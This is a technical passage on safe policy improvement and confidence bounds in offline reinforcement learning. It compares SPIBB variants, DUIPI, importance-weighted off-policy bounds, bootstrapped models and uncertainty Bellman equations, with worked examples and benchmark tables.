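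However, the size of the state space may not be a reliable guide to whether correlations matter, because they matter when a policy keeps returning to the same few states, as a good canoeist does. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the diagonal approximation, which ignores correlations, than against uncertainty propagation itself. At the speed Hans and Udluft measured in 2009, computing 10,000 policies with the full covariance matrix on a 5×5 river would have taken about 16 hours for each amount of logged data.

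DUIPI also had to be modified before it performed competitively, because it sometimes chose actions that never occurred in the log. Under a Dirichlet prior, an untried action is modeled as leading to a random state, which can seem attractive when the current state is bad. Scholl and colleagues set the probability of choosing such actions to zero wherever possible, and performance improved greatly.

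### Which methods come with a proof?

For SPIBB with the strict threshold, Laroche and co-workers proved that with probability $1-\delta$ the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's, in every state, by at most

$$\frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bigl[\,|S|\ln 2+\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)\,\bigr]}{N_\wedge}},$$

where $V_{max}$ is the largest absolute value a state can have. The relaxed version has no such proof.

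Nadjahi and co-workers claimed a proof for Soft-SPIBB as well, but Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relies on an assumption that fails. The assumption is that, under the baseline policy, the error measure $e$ grows on average by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$ per step. For a discount factor of 0.95, that limit is about 1.05.

Suppose an action leads to one of four final states with equal probability. If the log contains this action 100 times, each final state has about 25 visits. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so it is twice as large at the final states as it was one step earlier. On Random MDPs, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6. The proof does not hold without the assumption, but this does not show that Soft-SPIBB produces unsafe policies, and the method performed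 well in the comparison.

They then repaired the method by adding a condition. In every state, the new policy must choose actions whose recorded returns are on average at least as high as those of the baseline's actions. The resulting algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, has a short proof. The difference between the two policies' values is

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi_b}(s_0) = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\,\bigl[\pi(s,a)-\pi_b(s,a)\bigr],$$

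where $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under the new policy. If the recorded average returns were the true values $Q^{\pi_b}$, the added condition would make the inner sum at least zero everywhere. The error in those averages can lower it by at most $\epsilon\,G_{max}$, because of the budget, where $G_{max}$ is the largest absolute return. The visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with probability $1-\delta$ the new policy loses at most

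$$\frac{\epsilon\,G_{max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof requires independent returns for each state-action pair. A single long log does not provide them, because returns that start from two visits a few steps apart share most of their rewards.

Scholl and colleagues include DUIPI among the theoretically safe methods, but with the warning that its limit depends on a first-order approximation, omitted covariances and an assumed normal distribution. It has no proof comparable to the other two. (Anyone implementing DUIPI from their description should note that the printed variance update lacks the squares on two of its three derivatives.)

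### How much data a useful guarantee needs

SPIBB needed a much higher threshold to give a useful guarantee than to perform well. In the performance comparison, it did best on Wet-Chicken with a threshold of 7 observations. To guarantee with 95 per cent probability that the new policy is at most 8 worse than the baseline, the formula above requires a threshold of about 2.07 million. (The published figure of 1,832,114 corresponds to a probability of 5 per cent, apparently because of a mix-up between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.) If the baseline picks a random action in a fifth of the steps, it tries each alternative in 4 per cent of its visits to a state. A state would then need some 52 million visits before SPIBB could choose an alternative more often than the baseline does. Scholl and colleagues therefore left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees.

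They tested the other two methods on Wet-Chicken with such a baseline, whose value is 29.5, and chose settings for which each guarantee should hold with at least 99 per cent probability ($\xi=2.33$ for DUIPI). They ran Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB with two error measures. The Hoeffding version uses only the number of observations, while the Maurer–Pontil version also uses the observed variance of the returns. The table shows the mean value over the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs, with DUIPI's guaranteed value in the last column. The guaranteed value for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is always 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline.

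| Observations | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

A guaranteed value of 21.5 is barely better than the 20.7 that random actions earn. Even to guarantee this much, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB must stay close to the baseline. With a million observations and the Hoeffding error measure, it can move only about 7 per cent of the probability from the baseline's preferred action to an alternative in a state with an average number of visits.

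DUIPI did far better with large logs. Up to 50,000 observations, it only repeated the baseline's preferred actions. Its guaranteed value matched the baseline's at 100,000 observations and was well above it at 500,000, so an engineer could have known before installing the policy that it was very likely an improvement. But 500,000 observations is 4,000 per state-action pair on a river with 25 fields. When the required probability was 99.9 per cent, DUIPI needed 500,000 observations to go beyond the baseline's preferred actions, and its worst-case value at that point was 35.4 instead of 37.7.

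Unlike the earlier benchmarks, this experiment counted how often the guaranteed values held, and it set $\xi$ from a confidence level instead of tuning it. The values held in every run, although a 99 per cent limit could fail in about 100 of 10,000. Scholl and colleagues conclude that the guarantees may be too loose. DUIPI's guarantees are probably loose because every state in Wet-Chicken has a large positive value, which inflates the probability term. This inflation can hide the opposite error, which comes from leaving out correlations. The perfect record on this task therefore does not show that DUIPI's limits would hold on a plant with differently scaled rewards.

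### Work since 2022

Later research has tried to reduce the amount of data that the guarantees require. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) seek stronger performance guarantees for safe policy improvement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses structure in the model to extract more information from the same log. If several transition probabilities are known to depend on a common parameter, observations of one also help to estimate the others. The independent Dirichlet priors in the Siemens experiments could not use such knowledge.

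Other work extends the idea to harder tasks. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) covers partially observable tasks, in which the controller can't see the full state and has to rely on memory. Scholl and colleagues had named continuous tasks as perhaps the most relevant next step, since earlier attempts there lacked guarantees. Counting visits is of little use in such tasks because an exact state rarely occurs twice. *Deep SPI* (2025) combines safe policy improvement with world models (learned models of how the environment responds to actions).

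## Can a policy be judged before it is run?

A performance limit lets an engineer decide whether to install a policy without trying it on the plant. According to Schneegass and colleagues (2008), if the limit at the plant's start state is too low, the engineer has to collect more observations to reduce the uncertainty.

### Deploy, or collect more data

Suppose a new policy has to be worth at least 9, its plug-in value is 12, and its error bar is 3. With $\xi=2$ the lower limit is $12 - 2 \times 3 = 6$, so the engineer does not run the policy. Error bars shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so a log four times as long would halve the error bar and raise the limit to 9. If the plug-in value were 10, the engineer would need 36 times as much data as in the original log. If it were 8, more data would help only if it raised the estimate itself.

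The closed form for the variance has a separate term for each state-action pair, so it also shows where to collect more data. Suppose one rarely tried action, with four observations, contributes 8 of the total variance of 9. About 22 more trials of that action would reduce the variance as much as quadrupling the whole log. The old controller may never choose that action, though, so someone has to arrange the trials.

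An engineer who keeps collecting data until the limit is high enough is more likely to pass a policy by chance than one who checks only once. If the policy's true value exactly equals the required value and the errors are normal, a single check at $\xi=2$ has a 2.3 per cent probability of passing it. Checking after each of ten equal batches raises the probability of at least one pass to about 9 per cent. If the prior is right, Bayesian limits need no correction for repeated checks or for choosing the policy from the same log.

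The existing controller's value is a natural minimum to require of a new policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, advises that a narrow interval for the new policy's value, centred above that minimum, suggests the policy is safe to deploy, while a wide one means that the data do not support a confident claim. The survey also notes that judging a policy is easier than finding the best one, because the log only has to cover the situations that the policy being judged encounters.

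### Ranking policies by their limits

Hans calls the task self-assessment and tested it with two scores, in experiments that he and his co-workers first published in 2011. One score is the plug-in value averaged over all states, and the other is the average performance limit:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} V^\pi(s), \qquad J_u(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\bigl[V^\pi(s)-\xi\,\sigma V^\pi(s)\bigr].$$

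He also gives versions that weight each state by the probability of starting there, but he found the plain average a good substitute. An autonomous controller could install a new policy only if its score reached a set minimum.

$J_u$ is a reasonable score for ranking, but it is not the performance limit of the average value. Suppose there are 25 states, each with an error bar of 2. If their errors are independent, the error bar of the average is 0.4, so at $\xi=3$ the correct deduction is 1.2. $J_u$ deducts 6, which would be correct only if all the states shared a single error. A policy that passes the test on $J_u$ would therefore also pass with the correct deduction, but the test also rejects policies that should pass.

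Hans ran the experiment on archery, a one-dimensional Wet-Chicken river and Trap, the maze with a costly trap state:

1. Generate a log by random exploration, estimate an MDP from it and compute the ordinary best policy by value iteration.
2. Run the policy 100 times for 1,000 steps to measure its true performance, which the scores are not allowed to use.
3. Repeat this for 25 separate logs, and rank the 25 policies once by $J$ and once by $J_u$ with $\xi=3$.
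4. Record the average true performance of the best $m$ policies in each ranking, for every $m$ from 1 to 25.

He repeated the whole procedure 400 times for each task and log size, using 10,000 policies each time.

On archery with 300 observations per log, a policy picked at random earned 0.39 per step on average. The policy with the highest $J$ earned 0.43, and the one with the highest $J_u$ earned 0.48, close to the 0.5 possible when every move succeeds. With 500 observations, choosing by $J$ helped less, while choosing by $J_u$ did as well as before. With 1,000 and 2,000 observations, choosing by $J$ led to poor policies.

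The reason is that a policy built on one lucky shot from the border goes to the top of the ranking. Hans used a discount factor of 0.975, so an archer who hit with every shot would collect 40. If the data contain only one shot from a corner field and it hit, the plug-in value of shooting there is also about 40. The true value of shooting from a corner is about 2.4, and the best policy is worth 20. With 2,000 observations, $J$ had much the same range for good and bad policies, whereas $J_u$ rose with true performance.

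On Wet-Chicken, choosing the policy with the highest plug-in value $J$ was worse than choosing at random. Most policies learned from 2,000 observations were nearly optimal, but the few based on lucky escapes at the waterfall had the highest $J$. Ranking the policies by $J_u$ instead corrected this.

Trap was harder. Selecting by $J$ again gave poor policies, while selecting by $J_u$ gave good ones from logs of 300 and 500 observations. With 1,000 and 2,000 observations, $J_u$ also tended to give poor policies, though they were not as poor as those from $J$. The short route from the flag to the goal passes next to the trap. If the log contains no accidental slip into the trap from there, the short route looks safe and has a higher estimated value than the safer detour.

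Hans suggests a larger $\xi$ for the longer logs, but the prior may be the cause. He set the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ to 0.01 for each successor. Suppose the agent slips into the trap with probability 0.05 each time it passes. In a thousand random steps, it tries each of the 72 state-action pairs about 14 times, and the chance of no slip in 14 tries is nearly one half. If it never slips, the estimated probability of a slip is 0.0007 with an error bar of 0.007, so the true probability is seven error bars above the estimate. With 300 observations, the agent tries each pair only about four times. If it never slips in those tries, the true probability is 2.2 error bars above the estimate, which $\xi=3$ covers. Hans and Udluft's other prior divides the average number of successors by the number of states, which would set $\alpha$ to 3/18 here. After 14 tries without a slip, the true probability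 would then be only 1.7 error bars above the estimate.

The set-up favours neither score, but it is artificial. Hans points out that someone with 25 logs of the same plant would normally pool them and compute one policy. He regarded the experiment as preparation for continuous tasks, where learning from the same log several times can produce quite different policies.

### When there is no table of states

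A plant with continuous measurements has no finite table of transition probabilities, so error propagation has no Dirichlet posterior to start from. Hans considered training many value functions on resampled versions of the log and using their spread as the error bar. He rejected the idea because the spread would depend on the learning method as well as the data. A large neural network would give a wider spread than a small one trained on the same log. A probabilistic model such as a Gaussian process could supply a distribution over possible plants, but only with further assumptions about the problem.

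He therefore gave up on the error bar and looked for a better value estimate. The policies came from neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ), in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. In each round, the network learns to predict the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. NFQ produces a Q-function along with the policy, but this function was nearly useless for judging the policy.

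Fitted policy evaluation estimates the value again, with the policy held fixed:

1. Use the recorded rewards as the first targets.
2. Train a function approximator to predict the target from the recorded state and action.
3. Replace each target with $r_i+\gamma\,Q(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))$, where $s'_i$ is the recorded next state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the value over the start states in the log.

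The calculation never takes a maximum, so the estimate avoids the upward bias that maximising adds in every round. The policy also can't change during the calculation.

The approximator may still repeat the mistakes that led to a bad policy. Hans compares this to people whose incompetence keeps them from noticing it. He tried two remedies, a second log of the same size and a different kind of approximator (an ensemble of randomised regression trees). The table gives the correlation between estimated and true performance for Wet-Chicken and pole balancing.

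| Value estimate | Pole, 50 episodes | Pole, 100 episodes | Wet-Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function from NFQ | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Neural network, same log | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Neural network, second log | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Trees, same log | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Trees, second log | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.05. A second log helped the neural network every time but made no consistent difference to the trees. The comparison treats the second log as extra data, but an engineer with only one log would have to split it and compute the policy from less data. Changing the approximator requires no more observations. Trees are not inherently better for evaluating policies, however, since the correlation was lower when Hans used them to evaluate policies that trees had produced.

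Even the highest correlation, 0.63, accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation in true performance, but it was enough to improve the choice of policy. The next table shows average performance when choosing from 20 policies for the pole and 10 for Wet-Chicken, with the same log used for learning and evaluation.

| Choice | Pole, 50 episodes | Pole, 100 episodes | Wet-Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
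| One policy at random | 0.222 | 0.220 | 12.9 |
| Highest neural estimate | 0.255 | 0.273 | 13.1 |
| Highest tree estimate | 0.273 | 0.294 | 14.1 |
| Majority vote of all policies | 0.287 | 0.280 | 13.2 |
| Vote weighted by tree estimate | 0.296 | 0.301 | 13.7 |

On the pole with 50 episodes, letting all the policies vote on each action worked better than picking the one with the best estimate, but on Wet-Chicken picking one was better. Hans suggests that the policies switch from drifting to holding to paddling back at different points on the river, so a vote mixes incompatible plans. Picking the policy that agrees most often with the majority takes less computation. It earned 0.276 and 0.278 on the pole, as good as the tree estimate with 50 episodes but worse with 100.

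On Wet-Chicken, the neural estimate from the same log also worked for rejecting poor policies, but it worked less well for finding the best ones.

Hans then used the tree estimate to match policies to a changed plant. He trained 300 policies on poles of twelve different masses and let 20 randomly chosen policies balance a pole for 300 steps. He evaluated all 300 policies on this short log and formed a new ensemble from the best 20. The new ensembles did far better than random ones, especially with heavy poles, and extending the log to 600 steps helped little. The trial run was acceptable because the method assumes an expert has already checked that every policy in the pool works reasonably well.

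A correlation helps an engineer pick the best of 20 policies, but it can't replace a performance limit, because the engineer can't use it to tell whether that policy is good enough to install or how likely it is to fall short.

### Reweighting the old controller's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected. One family of methods does this without a model of the environment, by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the policy that collected them. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this weighting to compute a lower bound on the new policy's value.

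If $\pi_b$ is the old controller's policy and $G$ the return of a recorded run of $T$ steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weighted return is

$$X = G\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_b(s_t,a_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities cancel out of the ratio because both policies control the same plant. The average of $X$ over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action the new policy would take.

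The weights can be very large. Suppose the old controller of the two-state machine chose the hard setting half the time, and the new policy always chooses it. Each hour at the hard setting doubles the weight, and one hour at the gentle setting makes it zero. About one in a million records of 20 running hours has a nonzero weight, and that weight is about a million.

Standard bounds on an average depend on the largest possible value, so such weights make them useless. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap every weighted return at some threshold $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped returns $Y=\min(X,c)$ is also a lower bound for the policy. With $n$ independent runs, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

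$$V^\pi \ge \bar Y - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)}{n}}.$$

They choose the threshold $c$ using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest, so that the choice does not bias the bound.

One experiment used 100,000 recorded runs of up to 20 steps on a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316, but a value of more than a billion was possible. Two standard 95 per cent lower bounds were −5,831,000 and −129,703, for a quantity that can't be negative. An older bound that depends on the largest observed value gave 0.055, and the new one gave 0.154. An engineer can also use the formula in reverse, entering a required value to get the confidence with which the policy reaches it.

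This bound assumes much less than uncertainty propagation does. It needs no prior, no normal distribution and no table of states, and it holds for any number of runs. It remains valid if the old controller never took some of the new policy's actions, since the missing returns could only have raised the average. But it requires complete, independent runs and the probability with which the old controller chose each action. With five runs, the middle term of the formula exceeds 2, so the bound is always below zero.

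### Bootstrapping a model

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) presents a method that needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. The method samples runs from the log with replacement until the sample has as many runs as the log. It then builds a model from the sample and computes the new policy's value in that model. It repeats this process 2,000 times and uses the value that 95 per cent of the results exceed as the lower bound.

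This resembles Hans's sampling of whole models, but it uses resampling instead of a prior. It therefore fails on the machine's five hours without a trip, as relative frequencies do. No resampled log contains a trip, so running hard is worth 20 in all 2,000 models, and the lower bound is also 20.

Hanna and colleagues name two sources of bias in the model. The first is missing data. If the log has none for some action, the method must assume an outcome. In their car task, they assumed that an untried action leaves the car where it is, which lowers the estimate and so errs on the safe side. The second is a type of model that can't represent the real system, and more data does not remove this bias. In a task where a point mass steers around cliffs, an unsuitable regression model produced a lower bound that stayed too low as the log grew. A different error could equally have made it too high.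 They derived an upper limit on the bias but found it too loose to subtract from the lower bound.

The other method combines the two approaches. It starts from the reweighted returns and uses the model only to reduce their variance, so a wrong model makes the bound looser but does not bias it in large samples. In small samples, the estimate is biased towards the old policy's value. This is harmless if the engineer only wants to know whether the new policy is better than the old one, but it can overstate the value of a worse policy.

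On the car task, both methods needed less data than pure reweighting to give bounds close to the true value. The bounds were wrong less often than the permitted 5 per cent, except when the log contained only two runs.

| Method | What it assumes about the plant | What it needs from the log | When the stated probability holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty propagation | Finite MDP and a suitable prior | Single transitions | Approximately, for nearly normal errors |
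| Capped reweighting | No transition model; bounded returns | Independent runs and the old policy's action probabilities | For any number of runs |
| Bootstrapped model | The model type can represent the plant | Independent runs | In the limit of many runs |
| Reweighting with a model | Any model may serve | Independent runs and the old policy's action probabilities | In the limit of many runs |

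Hanna and colleagues recommend reweighting with a strict bound when safety must be guaranteed and there is enough data. They recommend the bootstrapped model when the new policy is deterministic or the old policy's action probabilities are unknown. Both conditions are common in industry, because ordinary value iteration produces deterministic policies and logs from earlier controllers may not record how those controllers chose actions. If the old controller was also deterministic, every method lacks data on the actions it didn't choose.

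### Intervals since 2025

An engineer can run a simulator as often as needed, but the simulated runs may be wrong. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses real runs to correct them. If the simulated estimate of a policy's value is 12 and real runs score 1 lower on average than their simulated counterparts, the corrected estimate is 11. Its error bar depends mainly on how precisely that gap can be estimated from the real runs. The real runs still need reweighting because they come from the old controller. Mandyam and colleagues report that, in tests on inventory management, robot control, sepsis treatment and hospital records, their intervals contained the true values and were at least as narrow as those from valid methods using only real data.

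They also have a method for a single start state, which the 2008 rule requires. It finds a band that contains, say, 95 per cent of the differences between single real and simulated runs, and adds it to the simulator's estimate. The band includes inherent randomness, so it does not shrink to zero as the log grows. If rare accidents dominate the average, the average difference can even lie outside the band. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that most interval methods apply only to the average return and don't describe how much individual outcomes vary.

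Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, return to finite tables. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps and a separate set of transition probabilities for each step. For such tables, the plug-in value is the same as the result of fitted Q-evaluation, the now common name for fitted policy evaluation. With $n$ runs in the log, its variance approaches

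$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)}\;\mathrm{Var}\bigl(r+V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\,\big|\,s,a\bigr),$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ uses action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.

This is the closed form from uncertainty propagation in different notation. Dividing the variance on the right by $n\,d_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)$, the expected number of observations of a state-action pair, gives the local variance. The sum then multiplies each local variance by the squared expected number of visits. Wang and colleagues show that, with large logs, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than the plug-in value. First-order error bars are therefore well justified when every relevant action has many observations.

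For smaller logs, the interval is the spread of the values re-estimated from artificial logs, which are generated by running the old policy in the estimated model. The method accepts single transitions, fragments of runs and complete runs. The table compares it with resampling complete runs, using a grid with a cliff where the new policy differs from the old one and a fall carries a penalty of 50. Each entry gives how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value, with their average width in brackets.

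| Runs in the log | Runs generated from the model | Complete runs resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% (687) | 93% (944) |
| 100 | 86% (96) | 99% (67) |
| 200 | 88% (5.6) | 94% (5.6) |
| 500 | 95% (3.5) | 93% (3.5) |
| 1,000 | 94% (2.5) | 94% (2.5) |

Each percentage comes from 100 repetitions, so differences of two or three points mean little. In the other test task, a small MDP with changing probabilities, generating runs from the model gave narrower intervals with similar coverage. On the cliff task at 50 runs, it also gave narrower intervals, but they missed the true value more than a quarter of the time. Neither method helps an engineer decide whether to run the policy at that sample size, because even the narrower interval's width is more than ten times the penalty for a fall.

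## How was the idea extended to variance equations and neural networks?

In their 2008 paper, Schneegass and colleagues sketched a version of error propagation for plants with continuous measurements. It replaces the table of Q-values with a formula that has adjustable weights.

### A linear value function

Their sketch builds on least-squares policy iteration, a method by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) that writes the Q-function as a weighted sum of features, $Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^Tw$. A feature is a number computed from the state and action, such as a turbine's load or its square. Let $\Phi$ hold the features of the recorded state-action pairs, $R$ the recorded rewards and $V'$ the current values of the recorded next states. A Bellman backup then fits the weights by least squares:

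$$w = A\,(R+\gamma V'), \qquad A = (\Phi^T\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^T,$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ keeps the weights from becoming too large.

This backup also has known derivatives. The derivative of $w$ is $A$ with respect to the rewards and $\gamma A$ with respect to the next values. Those values depend on the old weights and on the features $\Phi'$ of the next states, so $\Phi'$ plays the role that the transition probabilities had in the tabular case. The algorithm keeps one covariance matrix for the weights, the next values, $\Phi'$ and $R$, and updates it with $D\,C\,D^T$ as before. The engineer knows which next state followed each recorded action but not whether that state was typical, so the starting covariance of $\Phi'$ and $R$ has to represent this uncertainty.

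Suppose the log holds ten transitions from the repeating state of the earlier sections, eight repeats and two endings, and the only feature equals 1 in that state. The fit gives $w=2.86$, the plug-in value. Each recorded outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.126, and propagating this gives an error bar of 1.61 for the value. With one such feature per state-action pair, the linear method is the table method in different notation.

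Schneegass and colleagues say that their convergence result still holds if the matrix $\Phi'_aA$ never enlarges differences for any action $a$. They left open how to choose a probability distribution, with a prior, for next states and rewards in a continuous space, and how to handle a policy that chooses actions at random, which could make the weights themselves random. Their conclusion mentions an implementation of the linear version, but the paper reports no results from it.

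Schneegass and colleagues cite earlier work by Engel and co-workers, and by Rasmussen and Kuss, that avoids the need for a prior over next states by putting a Gaussian process prior on the value function itself. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the user specifies how strongly a function's values at nearby inputs are correlated. Each recorded reward is evidence about the difference between the value of one state and the discounted value of the next, and the posterior gives an error bar for every state's value. Data about one state also improve the estimates for similar states, which does not happen with independent Dirichlet priors. But the engineer has to specify beliefs about long-run values, which are probably harder to judge than what state a plant will be in a minute from now.

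### A Bellman equation for the variance

A different approach keeps the model but looks for a recursion simple enough for a neural network to learn. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived an upper limit on the posterior variance of the Q-values that has the same form as the Bellman equation. Let $P$, $R$ and $Q$ belong to a model drawn from the posterior, and let $\hat P$ be the posterior mean of $P$. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting,

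$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(s',a')\,P(s'|s,a)\,Q(s',a').$$

The derivation assumes that the system never visits a state twice in one run and that the rewards are bounded. It also needs independent posteriors for different states, which the paper uses without listing. It then takes four steps:

1. The values of the next states depend only on parameters of later states, so they are independent of $P(s'|s,a)$ and of the current reward. The variance of the reward is therefore a separate term.
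2. The sum over next states is an average, with weights $\pi\hat P$, of the quantities $PQ/\hat P$. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the variance of the sum is at most $\sum\pi\hat P\,\mathrm{Var}(PQ)/\hat P^2$.
3. Because $P$ and $Q$ are independent, $\mathrm{Var}(PQ)=\mathbb{E}[Q^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(P)+\hat P^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)$.
4. $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]$ is at most $Q_{max}^2$, where $Q_{max}$ is the largest absolute value that any policy could have.

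Together these steps give

$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(s',a')\,\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s',a'),$$

$$\nu(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\,R(s,a)+Q_{max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,P(s'|s,a)}{\hat P(s'|s,a)}.$$

The uncertainty Bellman equation replaces the inequality with an equality. Its solution is at least as large as the true variance everywhere, which can be proved by induction backwards from the last step of the task. The local term $\nu$ for a state-action pair depends only on data about that pair, and with a Dirichlet prior it shrinks like one over the number of visits.

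The uncertainty Bellman equation weights the next state's variance by $\gamma^2\hat P$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, whereas DUIPI weights it by $\gamma^2\hat P^2$. DUIPI treats the errors at the possible next states as independent, while the uncertainty Bellman equation allows for errors that all have the same sign. Without discounting, ten equally likely next states with an error bar of 1 each give a combined error bar of 0.32 under DUIPI and 1 under the uncertainty Bellman equation.

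In the RiverSwim calculation, the correct error bar for the first state was 365, and DUIPI gave 5.5. Using the weight $\gamma^2\hat P$ gives 402, which is slightly above the correct value, as expected for an upper bound.

O'Donoghue and colleagues contrast their recursion with exploration bonuses that add standard deviations along a path. In their example, one action leads to a single uncertain reward and another to a chain of $H$ uncertain rewards, and the two total values are equally uncertain. The errors along the chain are independent, so their variances add. Adding standard deviations instead overestimates the chain's uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt H$, or about 3.2 for ten steps. DUIPI-QM overestimates the uncertainty of such a chain in the same way. If one unknown quantity caused all the errors, though, adding standard deviations would be correct and adding variances would underestimate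 the uncertainty.

### From a bound to an equality

The factor $Q_{max}^2$ makes the local term very large. It charges for uncertain transitions even when all possible next states have the same value, so that the uncertainty does no harm. In 2020 Zhou and co-workers replaced it with

$$w(s)=\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_{a,s'}\pi(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)\,\bar V(s')\Bigr),$$

where $\bar V$ is the posterior mean of the value. This is the local variance of the full-matrix method without the reward part. Zhou and co-workers' equation still gives only an upper bound under the same assumptions, because it keeps the cautious weight $\gamma^2\hat P$.

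Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found the local term that makes the result exact. With known rewards, the variance $U$ of the value satisfies

$$U(s)=\gamma^2u(s)+\gamma^2\sum_{a,s'}\pi(s,a)\,\hat P(s'|s,a)\,U(s'),$$

$$u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}\bigl[\bar V(s')\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_P[V(s')]\bigr].$$

The left-hand term measures how much the mean value varies across next states drawn from the average model. The right-hand term, which is subtracted, is the part due to inherent randomness, averaged over all plausible models. If the data determine the model completely, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero.

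Luis and colleagues also write the new term as $u=w-g$, where $g$ is never negative. In the example with ten equally likely next states, the transition probabilities are known, so $w$ is zero. If the ten errors are independent, $g$ is 0.9 and the total variance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the same value as DUIPI gives. If the ten states share a single error, $g$ is zero and the variance is 1. The local term $u$ can therefore be negative, which corrects the excess variance that $\gamma^2\hat P$ carries over.

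In a small example from Luis and colleagues, two unknown probabilities can each take two values. The true variance at the start state is 15.7, but Zhou and co-workers' equation gives 21.3, which overstates the variance by 36 per cent and the standard deviation by about 16 per cent.

The exact equation has a practical weakness. To estimate the subtracted term, Luis and colleagues draw $N$ complete models from the posterior and compute the value function of each, but the spread of those $N$ value functions is already an estimate of the variance, as in Hans's sampling method. The exact equation requires solving $N+2$ Bellman equations instead of $N+1$. The extra equation might give a steadier estimate from few samples. In three exploration tasks, Luis and colleagues found that the estimate from the spread alone depended more on $N$ than their own did.

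### What happens when a state comes back

All of these equations assume that the agent never returns to a state, but a controller that holds a plant at one operating point constantly returns to the same states. In the one-state example, where $\hat P$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the same error enters at every step. The full-matrix method tracks the covariance between the probability and the next value, but the variance equations set it to zero.

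The table shows the error bar for the repeating state under each method. The local variances are those of the reward plus the discounted next value, because in this example the agent receives the reward on the transition.

| Calculation | Local variance | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | – | 1.79 |
| Full matrix, first order | 0.186 | 1.54 |
| DUIPI | 0.186 | 0.62 |
| Weight $\gamma^2\hat P$ with the first-order local variance | 0.186 | 0.73 |
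| O'Donoghue and colleagues, with $Q_{max}=10$ | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Zhou and co-workers | 0.249 | 0.84 |
| Luis and colleagues | 0.787 | 1.49 |

With the first-order local variance, the more cautious weight $\gamma^2\hat P$ hardly helps. The recursion multiplies the local variance by 1/(1 − 0.81 × 0.8) = 2.8, compared with 2.1 for DUIPI and 12.8 for the full-matrix method. Zhou and co-workers' "upper bound" is therefore less than half the true error bar here. O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound remains above the true error bar, but only because $Q_{max}^2$ is so crude.

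The error bar of 1.49 from Luis and colleagues' equation is surprisingly good, but it relies on the true posterior mean of the value, 3.48. A programmer might reasonably use the plug-in value instead, because the two would be equal if no state could be revisited. Here the plug-in value is 2.86, which reduces the error bar to 0.51.

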